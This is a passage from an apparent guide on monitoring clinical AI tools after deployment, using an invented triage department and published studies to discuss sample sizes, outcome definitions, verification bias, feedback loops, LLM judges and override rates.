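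Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, propose that each hospital test the tool on its past records, then run it silently, and then repeat the test regularly for as long as it uses the tool. They point out that if a model predicted readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, that would need explaining, because the patients and the care are so different. This is a good argument for local testing, but replacing external validation goes too far. External studies can warn a hospital off a tool that does badly everywhere, and a small hospital may have too few patients to rely on its own tests alone. Repeat tests after release are also harder to interpret because staff act on the alerts, which can change the outcomes the tool is predicting.

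### Choosing the period

The period has to be long enough to include a useful number of ill patients. In the invented emergency department, the baseline quarter covers 10,000 patients, but sensitivity depends only on the 360 who were critically ill. The usual 95% margin of error for a percentage is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the sensitivity and n is the number of ill patients. With p = 0.817 and n = 360, the margin is 0.04, or 4 percentage points either way. The department's measured sensitivity of 81.7% is therefore compatible with a true value anywhere from about 78% to 86%.

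| | Critically ill patients | Sensitivity | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients, one quarter | 360 | 81.7% | ±4.0 points |
| Under 65, one quarter | 160 | 90% | ±4.6 points |
| 65 or over, one quarter | 200 | 75% | ±6.0 points |
| All patients, one year | 1,440 | 81.7% | ±2.0 points |
| Hospital a tenth the size, one quarter | 36 | 81.7% | ±12.6 points |
| The same hospital, 65 or over | 20 | 75% | ±19.0 points |

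Halving the margin of error takes four times as many patients. The small hospital would need two and a half years to match the precision the larger department gets in one quarter, and by then its patients, its equipment or the tool itself would probably have changed. With 1,000 patients a quarter, it could still measure the share marked urgent to within about 2.3 percentage points, because that figure uses every patient.

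Rare conditions cause the same problem in large hospitals. Suppose one arrival in 1,000 has a particular condition, which gives the department ten cases a quarter. A tool that misses 25% of such cases would still catch all ten about 6% of the time, so catching all ten is weak evidence that a tool rarely misses the condition. Specialist services also have small samples. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports monthly results from a silent run at a children's hospital, which covered 1,052 admissions over six months, or about 175 a month. An accuracy of 80% in one of those months would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

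Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six published models on samples of different sizes and recommended at least 100 patients who had the outcome, ideally 200 or more. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, treat such rules only as a starting point, because precision also depends on the spread of the tool's scores. They simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated COVID-19 model, each on 100 patients, of whom about 43 deteriorated. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed rate of deterioration ranged from about 60% to 100% across the tests. A hospital that tested the model on a sample this small could have concluded that a sound model was faulty, or adjusted it for no reason.

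Riley and colleagues advise choosing the target precision first. The hospital then estimates how common the outcome will be, how well the tool will perform and how its scores will be distributed, and calculates how many patients it needs to reach the target precision for each performance measure. The largest of these numbers is the minimum sample size. The method's weakness is that the hospital must guess the performance it is trying to measure. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) replaces the single guess with a range of plausible values, and can then give the probability that a planned sample will produce precise enough estimates.

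A longer baseline period gives a more precise estimate but mixes seasons and practices. A full year would cut the invented department's margin to 2 points, but its average might not describe any month in that year. If doctors started ordering a new blood test in June, half the baseline would reflect the old practice and half the new. A short period is more current, but its estimate is noisier and reflects the season it was taken in. In the study of Epic's second version, Emory's figures come from August and September and Michigan's from November to March, so the season may account for some of the difference between them. Oregon's 17 months include most of two winters but only one summer.

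For most hospitals, the best compromise is to keep at least a year of data, stored by month. The department can then use the latest quarter as its main baseline and still compare winter with winter. The baseline should start after the most recent change to the tool. The London mammography team, for example, reset its threshold after about two weeks, so a baseline for later monitoring should exclude those weeks. The baseline period also shouldn't roll forward automatically. If the department compared each quarter only with the one before, sensitivity could fall by a percentage point every quarter for years without any single comparison looking bad.

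### Recording who the patients were

The department will later have to work out what its figures would have been with a different set of patients, and it can't do that from a two-by-two table. It needs a record for every patient in the baseline period, containing:

- Characteristics such as age, sex, main complaint, existing illnesses and whether the patient came by ambulance.
- The inputs exactly as the tool received them, including missing values. A later correction to a blood pressure reading should not overwrite the reading that the tool used.
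- The score as well as the mark. From "urgent" and "routine" alone, nobody can calculate what a different threshold would have done.
- The software version, the threshold in force, the date and time, and whether staff could see the output.
- The reference outcome, once someone has established it, and how they did so.

The department also needs a record of patients the tool did not score. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the second version's scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore had to leave out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. If a hospital's laboratory started returning results faster, some of them would be counted, and the tool would appear to have changed.

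### Fixing the measures and subgroups

If a tool scores each patient many times, the hospital must also decide what counts as one result. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model silently at three Boston-area hospitals, without fine-tuning it. Their data cover 31,951 hospitalizations, 1,049 of them with sepsis. The model produced a new score every 15 minutes, and the researchers counted a score of 25 or more as an alert.

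They first measured performance per patient, using the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUC of 0.86 and a positive predictive value of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. They then measured performance per prediction. At every hour of a patient's stay, starting two hours after admission, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The average AUC fell to 0.62 and the positive predictive value to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

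The model and the patients were the same, so the whole difference came from how results were counted. Suppose a patient sets off a false alert on Monday and develops sepsis on Thursday. Counting by patient ignores the Monday alert because it falls outside the eight hours before sepsis began, but counting by prediction treats it as an error. Patients without sepsis also had shorter stays, with a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, which gave the model less time to raise a false alert. The four-system study found a gap in the same direction. At Michigan, the positive predictive value was 13% by encounter but 3% by prediction with a 12-hour window.

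Tuttle and colleagues consider the patient count too optimistic, but they accept that the prediction count depends on the chosen windows and is harder to interpret. Counting by patient is a reasonable way to check whether the tool flags people with sepsis at some point beforehand, while counting by prediction is closer to what a nurse experiences when an alert appears. Either can serve as a baseline if the hospital records which it used, along with the windows and any rule for silencing repeat alerts. When the researchers simulated silencing alerts for eight hours, the AUC fell again, to 0.53. If a new analyst switched counts, the hospital could see its positive predictive value drop from 14.5% to 4% and look for a fault that did not exist. The invented triage tool avoids this problem because it marks each patient once, on arrival.

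The hospital should also choose its subgroups in advance, because anyone who checks enough of them afterwards will find one that got worse by chance. Age is an obvious choice for a sepsis model. In the Boston data, the model's specificity was 99% for patients under 34 but 68% for those over 69, and the AUC for the older group was only 0.75. The younger group included 54 cases of sepsis, so its sensitivity of 35% has a margin of error of about 13 points. A subgroup that small is still worth recording, but the hospital would need data from several periods to detect anything except a very large change.

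### Writing down how large a fall matters

How large a fall in sensitivity matters depends on the harm to patients. In the invented department, each percentage point of sensitivity represents 3.6 critically ill patients a quarter, so a fall of 5 points would mean 18 more people waiting with a routine mark when they needed urgent care. The department should also set a limit for false alarms. If the share of patients marked urgent rose from 16.2% to 20%, staff would have 380 more patients marked urgent each quarter, or about four a day. The senior nurses are the people to ask whether staff could cope.

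Suppose the department decides that a 5-point fall in overall sensitivity matters. The baseline and the later quarter each have a margin of error, so the difference between them has a margin of about 5.6 points, and one quarter's data can't reliably distinguish a 5-point fall from chance. The department could use six months of data on each side, which reduces the margin to 4 points but delays the answer, or it could investigate smaller falls and accept that some will be false alarms. It should not raise the limit to 10 points because its data are noisy, since missing 18 more patients does the same harm whether or not the data can confirm the fall.

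The department needs to write down a minimum level of performance as well as a limit on how far performance can fall, because a tool can hold steady at a level that was never good enough. The Toronto team's clinicians set a target of 90% sensitivity for the kidney model because they judged a missed blockage especially harmful. By that standard, the triage tool's 75% among older patients would be unacceptable from the first day. The department needs to decide before going live whether the baseline meets its minimum.

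Ardic and Dinc (2026), in *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, recommend linking each measure to an action in advance. They present this as an untested template, but it takes little work to follow. The invented department's entry for older patients might list a baseline sensitivity of 75% (150 of 200), a limit of 65%, and, as the action, a review of every missed patient by a named doctor within two weeks.

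## Finding out which recommendations were right

So far the invented department has had a correct reference outcome for every patient. A real department has to work one out from later diagnoses, admissions, deaths or an expert's reading of the record. This is easy for some tools because hospitals already record the outcome. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a surgical risk calculator built on data from 1,414,006 patients, whose hospitals had recorded who died or had a complication. Other tools need experts to supply the answer. Researchers tested a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina against the majority decision of at least seven ophthalmologists.

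Every source of evidence about whether a recommendation was right has a drawback. Deaths are hard to dispute, but many critically ill patients survive because staff treat them in time, so a count of deaths misses them. Admissions depend partly on how many beds are free. Diagnosis codes cost almost nothing to collect, but staff often write them for billing. Expert review comes closest to what the department wants to know, but it is slow and experts disagree. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists judged whether an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. Their agreement was only slight to fair, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on which urologist's judgments it was compared with.

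### The definition changes the figures

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of definition affects the model's assessed performance. They ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model silently on 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham and evaluated its scores against three definitions of sepsis that a computer can apply to patient records.

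| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Research and building models | US hospital quality reporting | Public health surveillance |
| Encounters with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| AUC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Positive predictive value | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median warning before sepsis began | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

The hospitals had trained the model on Sepsis-3, but it ranked patients most accurately under SEP-1. Its positive predictive value was still lower under SEP-1 than under Sepsis-3, largely because fewer than half as many patients met the SEP-1 definition. Neither of these definitions is simply the right one, and nor is a third, the Adult Sepsis Event definition. When checked against medical records, Sepsis-3 identifies more of the real infections than the Adult Sepsis Event definition does, but it also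 produces more false positives.

If an analyst used Sepsis-3 for the baseline and the Adult Sepsis Event definition a year later, the AUC would fall from 0.89 to 0.85 and the positive predictive value would roughly halve, even if the model and patients were the same. The hospital should therefore keep the exact code it uses to identify sepsis cases, and recalculate the baseline whenever that code changes. It may have to do so soon, because a revised Adult Sepsis Event definition is under consideration.

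The choice of reference outcome can change which product looks best. *Beyond overall accuracy*, a review of AI tools that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, describes a study of migrants in which one product came first against laboratory tests and another against experts' reading of the X-rays. The review also gives an example of a reference outcome that was often wrong. Among people who lived with tuberculosis patients, a single routine sputum test found only 7 of 23 cases. Further tests or follow-up found tuberculosis in more than 30% of people with a high AI score and a negative first test. A hospital relying on the first test would have counted those correct flags as false alarms.

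A definition can also put the start of an illness too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A clinician reading a written case may recognize sepsis sooner than one on a busy ward, so seven hours could be too high. But if the figure is roughly right, the median warning of 3.4 hours in the Boston data would often come after a doctor should have started treatment.

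### Outcomes arrive late

The department can find out within a day who went to intensive care, but it must wait a month to count 30-day readmissions. A cancer that a mammography tool missed may not be found for a year or more.

Suppose the triage tool's sensitivity among older patients drops from 75% to 65% on 1 January, so that it misses 20 more of them each quarter. If the department waits 30 days for outcomes and spends another month reviewing records, it won't have sensitivity figures for January to March until the end of May. By then the tool will have missed about 33 more patients than it would have before the drop. If the outcome appeared in the record within a day and needed no review, the department could have the same figures in early April, when the tool would have missed about 20 more. Even then, one quarter's data might not be enough to show that the drop was real.

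Which outcome data to use depends on the purpose of monitoring. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, distinguish estimating a model's performance accurately from limiting the number of patients exposed to a faulty model. People preparing an annual report can wait for the best outcome data, but a hospital trying to protect next week's patients may do better with a rougher measure that it can get sooner.

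Checking outcomes too early can make correct recommendations look wrong. Suppose a fifth of the diagnoses in the invented department take more than two weeks to reach the record. An analyst who checked after two weeks would find about 235 of the 294 critically ill patients whom the tool had marked urgent. The other 59 would look like false alarms, lowering the positive predictive value from 18.2% to 14.5%. The most recent weeks would always look worst, so the tool would seem to be in permanent decline. To avoid this, the department should use the same follow-up time for every patient, including those in the baseline, and leave out patients who have not yet completed it.

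### Misses among patients nobody checks

When the tool marks a patient urgent, they get tests and see a doctor, so the department soon learns whether the tool was right. A patient marked routine may see a nurse and go home. If that patient was critically ill, the department may find out only if they come back, but they may instead go to another hospital or die at home. Statisticians call the resulting error in estimates of the tool's accuracy verification bias.

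In the baseline quarter, the tool catches 294 critically ill patients and misses 66. If the department hears about only a third of the missed patients, it will count 22 misses and calculate a sensitivity of 93% instead of the true 81.7%. If the tool then gets worse and misses 86 of 360 patients, the department will hear about 29 of them and calculate 90%. The true sensitivity will have fallen by between 5 and 6 percentage points, but the calculated sensitivity will have fallen by less than half that.

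The same thing happens with many diagnostic tools. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, a review of tests for thyroid lumps, found that verification bias was the most common bias in the studies it covered, because laboratories generally had tissue only from lumps that surgeons had removed. *Beyond overall accuracy* warns that tuberculosis programmes can't show that a negative AI result is safe to rely on if they rarely test the people who get one.

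The remedy is to check a random sample of the patients the tool did not flag. In the invented department, 66 of the 8,382 patients marked routine were critically ill, or about 1 in 127, so an audit of 500 would find about four. It could easily find one instead, which would give an estimated sensitivity of 95%, or eight, which would give 69%.

| Patients audited each quarter | Expected misses found | Likely range | Sensitivity that range implies |
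|---|---|---|---|
| 500 of all 8,382 marked routine | 4 | 1–8 | 69–95% overall |
| 1,000 of all 8,382 | 8 | 3–13 | 73–92% overall |
| 2,000 of all 8,382 | 16 | 9–22 | 76–89% overall |
| 500 of the 1,310 aged 65 or over | 19 | 13–26 | 69–81% among older patients |

These ranges reflect only random variation from sampling. They also assume that the department checks every patient marked urgent and that the reviewers make no mistakes.

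For the whole department, an audit of 2,000 patients a quarter would be large enough to be useful. That is about 150 records a week, or more than 330 hours a quarter at ten minutes a record. An audit of 1,000 would usually detect if the number of misses doubled, but not if it rose by less. For most departments, the last row of the table is the best use of reviewing time. The tool misses about 1 in 26 of the older patients it marks routine, against 1 in 442 of the younger ones, so 500 reviews of older patients find almost five times as many misses as 500 spread across all ages. The department should still audit some younger patients so that it can tell if the tool has started missing more of them.

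When a hospital samples some groups more heavily than others, it has to correct for that when calculating sensitivity. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* describes a common design in which researchers check, say, 50 flagged and 50 unflagged cases. If reviewers checked 100 urgent and 100 routine patients from the invented department, they would expect to find about 18 critically ill patients among those marked urgent and 0.8 among those marked routine. Dividing 18 by 18.8 gives a sensitivity of 96%, which is far too high because the audit covered 1 in 16 of the urgent patients but only 1 in 84 of the routine ones. Scaling each sample up to the size of its group brings the estimate back to about 82%.

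One laboratory already runs an audit of this kind. *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* describes software that looks for traces of leukaemia that remain after treatment. Each month, experts recheck 14 randomly chosen negative cases. Over half a year they recheck 84 of about 444, and they allow at most one error in those 84. Passing gives the laboratory 95% confidence that at least 95% of its negative results are right. That standard would be much too loose for the triage tool. Only 3.6% of the department's patients are critically ill, so a tool that marked everyone routine would meet it.

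### When acting on an alert prevents the outcome

Even a complete set of outcomes can be misleading if the tool has changed them. For example, a deterioration alert that prevents a cardiac arrest is then counted as a false alarm. Feng and colleagues work through a similar case, a model that predicts unplanned readmissions within 30 days.

Each patient has two possible outcomes. Y(0) is what the outcome would be if the hospital discharged the patient with no extra follow-up, and Y(1) is what it would be if the hospital also booked an appointment for five days after discharge. Each equals 1 if the patient is readmitted and 0 if not. The clinician sees the predicted risk and chooses whether to book the appointment (A = 1) or not (A = 0), so the hospital observes only Y(A), the outcome under the care the patient received.

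Suppose the model flags 200 of 1,000 patients, and 60 of the 200 would be readmitted if none of them had follow-up. The positive predictive value without follow-up, P(Y(0) = 1 | flagged), is then 30%. But clinicians trust the model and book appointments for 160 of the 200, which halves those patients' risk. Of the 160, 24 are readmitted instead of 48. Of the 40 without appointments, 12 are readmitted. The hospital counts 36 readmissions among the 200 flagged patients and calculates a positive predictive value of 18%.

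The follow-up worked, and this makes the model appear to have got worse. If clinicians came to trust the model more and booked appointments for 190 of the 200, the figure would drop to about 16%, even though neither the model nor the patients had changed.

Among the patients the model does not flag, the error goes the other way. Suppose 80 of these 800 patients would be readmitted without follow-up, so a prediction of no readmission is right 90% of the time. Clinicians are worried about 100 of the 800 and book appointments for them, including 30 of the 80 who would otherwise return. If the hospital then looks only at the 700 without follow-up, it finds 50 readmissions and concludes that the prediction is right 93% of the time. This estimate is too high because it leaves out the 100 patients who account for 30 of the model's 80 mistakes.

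One remedy uses treatment records to give more weight to the flagged patients who got no follow-up. In the example, flagged patients had a 20% chance of getting none, so each of the 40 who got none counts as five patients. The 12 readmissions among them count as 60 out of 200, which gives the correct rate of 30%. In practice, the hospital would estimate the chance of no follow-up separately for different kinds of patient. This method works only if the records contain everything that affected both the clinician's choice and the patient's risk. It also needs some flagged patients to go without follow-up, and there are likely to be fewer of them when the model is more accurate.

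With randomization, the hospital doesn't have to estimate the chances because it sets them itself. Feng and colleagues consider randomizing the follow-up. A hospital could instead hide the tool's output for a random sample of patients while still recording it. This is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether the tool helps and staff assess every patient fully anyway. It would be wrong to hide an alert when good evidence shows that it saves lives. The sample may also be too small. If the invented department hid the mark for 5% of its patients, the sample would include only 18 critically ill people a quarter, and the estimate of the tool's sensitivity would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Collecting as many critically ill patients as the baseline quarter had would take five years. But hiding the output can also show whether patients do better when staff see it, which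 can't be learned from accuracy figures.

Feng and colleagues compared these approaches in a simulation in which the relationship between patients and readmissions changed after the 500th patient. Monitoring that ignored the effect of treatment raised an alarm fastest when the change affected everyone, partly because the positive predictive value had already dropped when the model went live. In other cases it was among the slowest methods. Randomized data sped up detection when the change affected patients with follow-up, but slowed it when the change affected patients without follow-up, because randomization left fewer of them to observe.

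The most sensitive method compared each patient's predicted risk under the care they received with what happened to them, and looked for any group whose predictions were too extreme. It worked about equally well with and without randomization, and Feng and colleagues consider the non-randomized version a reasonable choice for this model. They note that an alarm may come from a small group for which the model was never well calibrated, and that the result is harder to interpret than a positive predictive value. Without randomization, the method assumes that the records capture the reasons for treatment. It also needs a model that predicts a separate risk for each kind of care, which the invented triage tool does not do.

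The simplest remedy is to choose an outcome that treatment cannot alter. Treating a patient promptly because the tool marked them urgent may prevent a death, but it won't change what a blood sample taken on arrival shows about damage to the heart. For a triage tool, the patient's condition on arrival is therefore a better reference outcome than death. However, staff may take the sample only because the tool marked the patient urgent, which brings back the problem of selective checking. The department would also need to test a random selection of patients the tool marked routine.

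A tool can also make its own predictions come true. Feng and colleagues note that an emergency department might be more likely to readmit a patient whom the model had flagged as high-risk. If the department counts that readmission as a correct prediction, the model looks better than it is. Measured performance can therefore be too high or too low, and a hospital needs to know what staff did after each flag to tell which.

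### When the score repeats what doctors already suspect

A tool's prediction may also be right but add nothing people didn't already know. Epic's first sepsis model is often said to have dropped from 87% to 53% accuracy when it could use only data from before a blood culture. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, writes that the model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the University of Michigan's press release for the original study, uses similar wording.

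That study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), covered 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. The two figures are AUCs of 0.87 and 0.53, which measure how well the scores ranked patients. Over the whole stay, 79% of sepsis patients scored high enough for an alert.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
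|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before staff ordered a blood culture | 0.53 | Not reported | 5.9% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Most of the fall in AUC from 0.87 to 0.53 comes from leaving out scores given after the patient already met the criteria for sepsis, and has little to do with blood cultures. Those scores were no use as predictions, and leaving them out lowers the AUC to 0.62. The further drop to 0.53, or to 0.47 when only scores from before any sign of treatment are counted, is the evidence that the model relied on clinicians' suspicions. When doctors suspect sepsis, they order blood cultures, antibiotics and a test for lactate, which can rise in sepsis. Antibiotics were among the model's inputs, so a high score could partly reflect a doctor's earlier decision.

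Part of that further drop occurred because less information is available early in a stay. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 orders in their records at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without current orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. This suggests that roughly 0.09 of Epic's 0.15 drop came from having less data earlier in the stay, and the rest from losing clues from what doctors had already done.

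The newer version seems less dependent on those clues. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, report that this version's AUC fell from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90 when researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found no loss under Sepsis-3 when the cut-off was an order for cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the cut-off was the first lactate order. A lactate test may show that a doctor suspects sepsis, or it may be routine screening. A hospital should test more than one of these orders as the cut-off before concluding that a tool gives early warning.

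Yang and colleagues distinguish this problem from data leakage, in which a test of the model uses information that did not exist at the time of the prediction. Here the order is already in the record, so an ordinary check for leakage finds nothing wrong. They cite a study of about 42.9 million hospitalizations in which models that used only administrative data and care-team activity, with no laboratory results, vital signs or notes, came close to the published results of models using full records.

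A tool that relies on test orders can get worse when a hospital changes how it orders tests, even if the patients stay the same. For example, if a hospital told nurses to measure lactate in every patient with a fever, an order would no longer mean that a doctor was worried. The hospital should calculate the tool's performance twice, once with all scores before the outcome and once with only those before the first sign that clinicians suspected the condition. The second calculation shows whether the tool is useful as an early warning.

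### Grading free text with a second AI model

No later event confirms whether a note or a piece of advice was right, so someone has to read it. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that human assessment cost $5 to $10 per answer in recent tests, and Abou Mrad and colleagues describe one vendor whose software drafts notes for more than a million encounters a week. Because human review is so expensive, many developers use an AI judge, a second language model that reads the output and the source material, such as a transcript of the consultation, and grades the output against written criteria.

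AI judges can do well on narrow tasks. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge graded 1,285 exchanges in which an assistant at the Mayo Clinic answered patients' questions about their procedures. It agreed with physicians on the category for 93.1% of the exchanges. But high agreement can hide the errors that matter most. If clinicians rate 5 of 100 notes unsafe and the judge passes all 100, it agrees with them 95% of the time but misses every unsafe note. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test of decision-support software for children's care in which judges told to pass or fail each answer passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

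LLM judges are especially poor at noticing missing facts. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one error, and checked how often a judge gave the flawed note the lower score. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 0.50. In three published audits of AI note-taking software, omissions were the most common kind of error, making up 54% to 86.3% of the total.

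Changing the instructions or having judges vote did not solve the problem. Having the judge list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped more. The best version still caught only 36.9% of the notes with an omission, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the sound ones. The lead author works at a company, Composo, but other researchers have found the same weakness. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested judges on answers to patients' questions and got AUCs of 0.49 to 0.66 for telling incomplete answers from complete ones. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all answers. When judge and clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only 24.6% of the time. These judges used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

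The choice of judge also matters a great deal. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, tested six models with downloadable weights on German hospital documents. The judges caught between 13% and 90% of the harmful errors in letters to patients, depending on the model and its instructions. When comparing an AI-written discharge summary with a human-written one, all of them tended to choose the AI-written one. If a hospital used such a judge to compare its AI summaries with its doctors' own, the comparison would be biased towards the AI.

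The main argument for using judges anyway is that clinicians can check them. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that clinicians regularly review a random sample of outputs, including ones the judge has passed, without knowing its verdict. The sample has to be random because a judge can't refer problems it doesn't detect to a human. Hiding the verdict matters because people defer to AI. In one study of mammogram reading, wrong AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy. Abou Mrad and colleagues also advise finalizing the judge's model and instructions before testing it. In an audit of three commercial note-taking products, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

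They present these requirements as proposals that still need testing, but clinicians can review large numbers of outputs. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomized trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of AI advice and rated 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 11 clearly so. All 1,000 came from cases in which the AI had raised its most serious alert, so the review did not cover cases in which the AI should have raised an alert and did not.

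Random audits can check a judge's accuracy if they are large enough. Suppose 1% of the notes a judge passes have a dangerous omission. An audit of 500 passed notes would cost $2,500 to $5,000 at the prices above and find about five such omissions. That is enough to show that the judge misses them, but too few to tell whether it has become somewhat worse. An audit of 20 would find none about four times in five.

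## Tracking recommendations before outcomes are known

The hypothetical department may have to wait months for its sensitivity figures. In the meantime, it can check what the tool recommends, whether the tool still gives the same answers for stored cases, and whether the tool's inputs have changed, all without knowing which patients were critically ill. These checks are quick and can help staff decide where to look for problems, but they don't measure how often the tool is right.

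### Recommendation rates and scores

The tool assesses about 770 patients a week and marks about 125 of them (16.2%) urgent. The share marked urgent has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points in a single week and 0.7 points over a quarter. If someone changed the threshold by mistake and the share rose to 20%, the department would probably notice within a week or two.

Breast screening shows how a recommendation rate can expose a problem. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) tested an AI system on mammograms from a UK screening programme. At the vendor's preset threshold, the system would have recalled 48.3% of women, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The programme itself had recalled 5.0%, as de Vries and colleagues report. Local calibration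 brought the AI's rate down to 13.0%, but it roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography machines. Anyone tracking the recall rate would have seen the jump long before they knew which women had cancer.

A serious fault can also leave the rate almost unchanged. Suppose the triage tool's sensitivity among patients aged 65 or over falls from 75% to 65%. It then marks 20 fewer people urgent each quarter, and the share of all patients marked urgent falls from 16.2% to 16.0%. Among older patients the share falls from 34.5% to 33.5%, well within the margin of error of about 2 points. More than four fifths of the tool's urgent marks are false alarms, so even a large change in sensitivity has little effect on the total.

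Changes in two groups can cancel out in the overall rate. If the tool started marking 12.6% of younger patients urgent instead of 11.6%, and 30.5% of older patients instead of 34.5%, it would mark 80 more younger patients and 80 fewer older ones, and the overall rate would still be 16.2%. The department should therefore track the rate in each subgroup it chose for its baseline, and a hospital with several sites should track the rate at each site.

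A clinic should also track the full range of scores. When Larsen and colleagues ran two versions of the mammography reader Transpara on the same examinations, the share with the top score of 10 rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%, but the share with a score of 1 fell from 12.2% to 9.0% and the share with a score of 2 rose from 5.0% to 9.1%. A clinic that counted only the top scores could have mistaken the difference for ordinary variation.

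All these figures also change when the patient population changes, so the department has to compare them with what an unchanged tool would recommend for its current patients.

### When staff override the tool

Staff override the tool when they decide not to follow its recommendation. If nurses start moving many patients from routine to urgent, they may have noticed a fault before any outcome data arrive. But an override only shows that someone disagreed with the tool, and that person may be wrong.

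In the 2026 study *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear, then saw the AI's recommendation and gave a final diagnosis. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They rejected the AI's recommendation in 104 of those 499, and their final diagnosis was right in only 33 of the 104. They accepted the recommendation in the other 395 and were right in 379. A hospital that counted every rejection as an AI error would have judged this AI to be much worse than it was.

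The override rate also depends on which clinicians are working. In the same study, professors rejected 34% of the recommendations they had first disagreed with, while senior residents rejected 16%. These percentages are based on only 26 and 30 rejections, but if the difference holds, a change in the staff rota could double the override rate without any change in the tool.

A hospital has to compare its override rate with its own baseline, because there is no normal rate to use. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, a review of 50 studies, found only four that reported an override rate, and those rates ranged from 12% to 38%. The hospital also has to decide how to count overrides. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes a screen on which radiologists could click to agree or disagree with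 the AI, but they took part voluntarily, and volunteers may not be typical. For the triage tool, it would be better to compare each mark with the urgency the nurse finally recorded, because this covers every patient and takes no extra work.

A low or falling override rate doesn't necessarily mean the tool is working well, because staff may have stopped checking its recommendations. Kishore and Navaneethan (2026), in *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*, list override records as one way to guard against this habit, called automation bias, but found no one using them for that purpose in endocrinology.

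The most useful overrides in the invented department are those from routine to urgent, because some of these patients will be urgent cases the tool missed. A doctor could review these overrides every week and might find a pattern, such as several older patients with the same complaint. The department could not use them to estimate the tool's sensitivity, because nurses will overlook some of the same patients as the tool.

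### Running the same cases again

A fixed case set is a stored set of past cases that the hospital repeatedly runs through the tool. Because the patients in it never change, a different answer must come from the model, its settings, the data feed or the random variation that some models show. A change in the recommendation rate alone doesn't show whether the tool or the patients changed.

Radiation oncology departments have similar routines for their software. *Integrating natural language processing into radiation oncology* recommends regular tests on a stable reference dataset, and further tests after downtime or a minor change such as new computing hardware. *Quality Management for Radiation Oncology In-House Software Products* recommends repeating the same tests when a connected system changes, even if the software has not changed.

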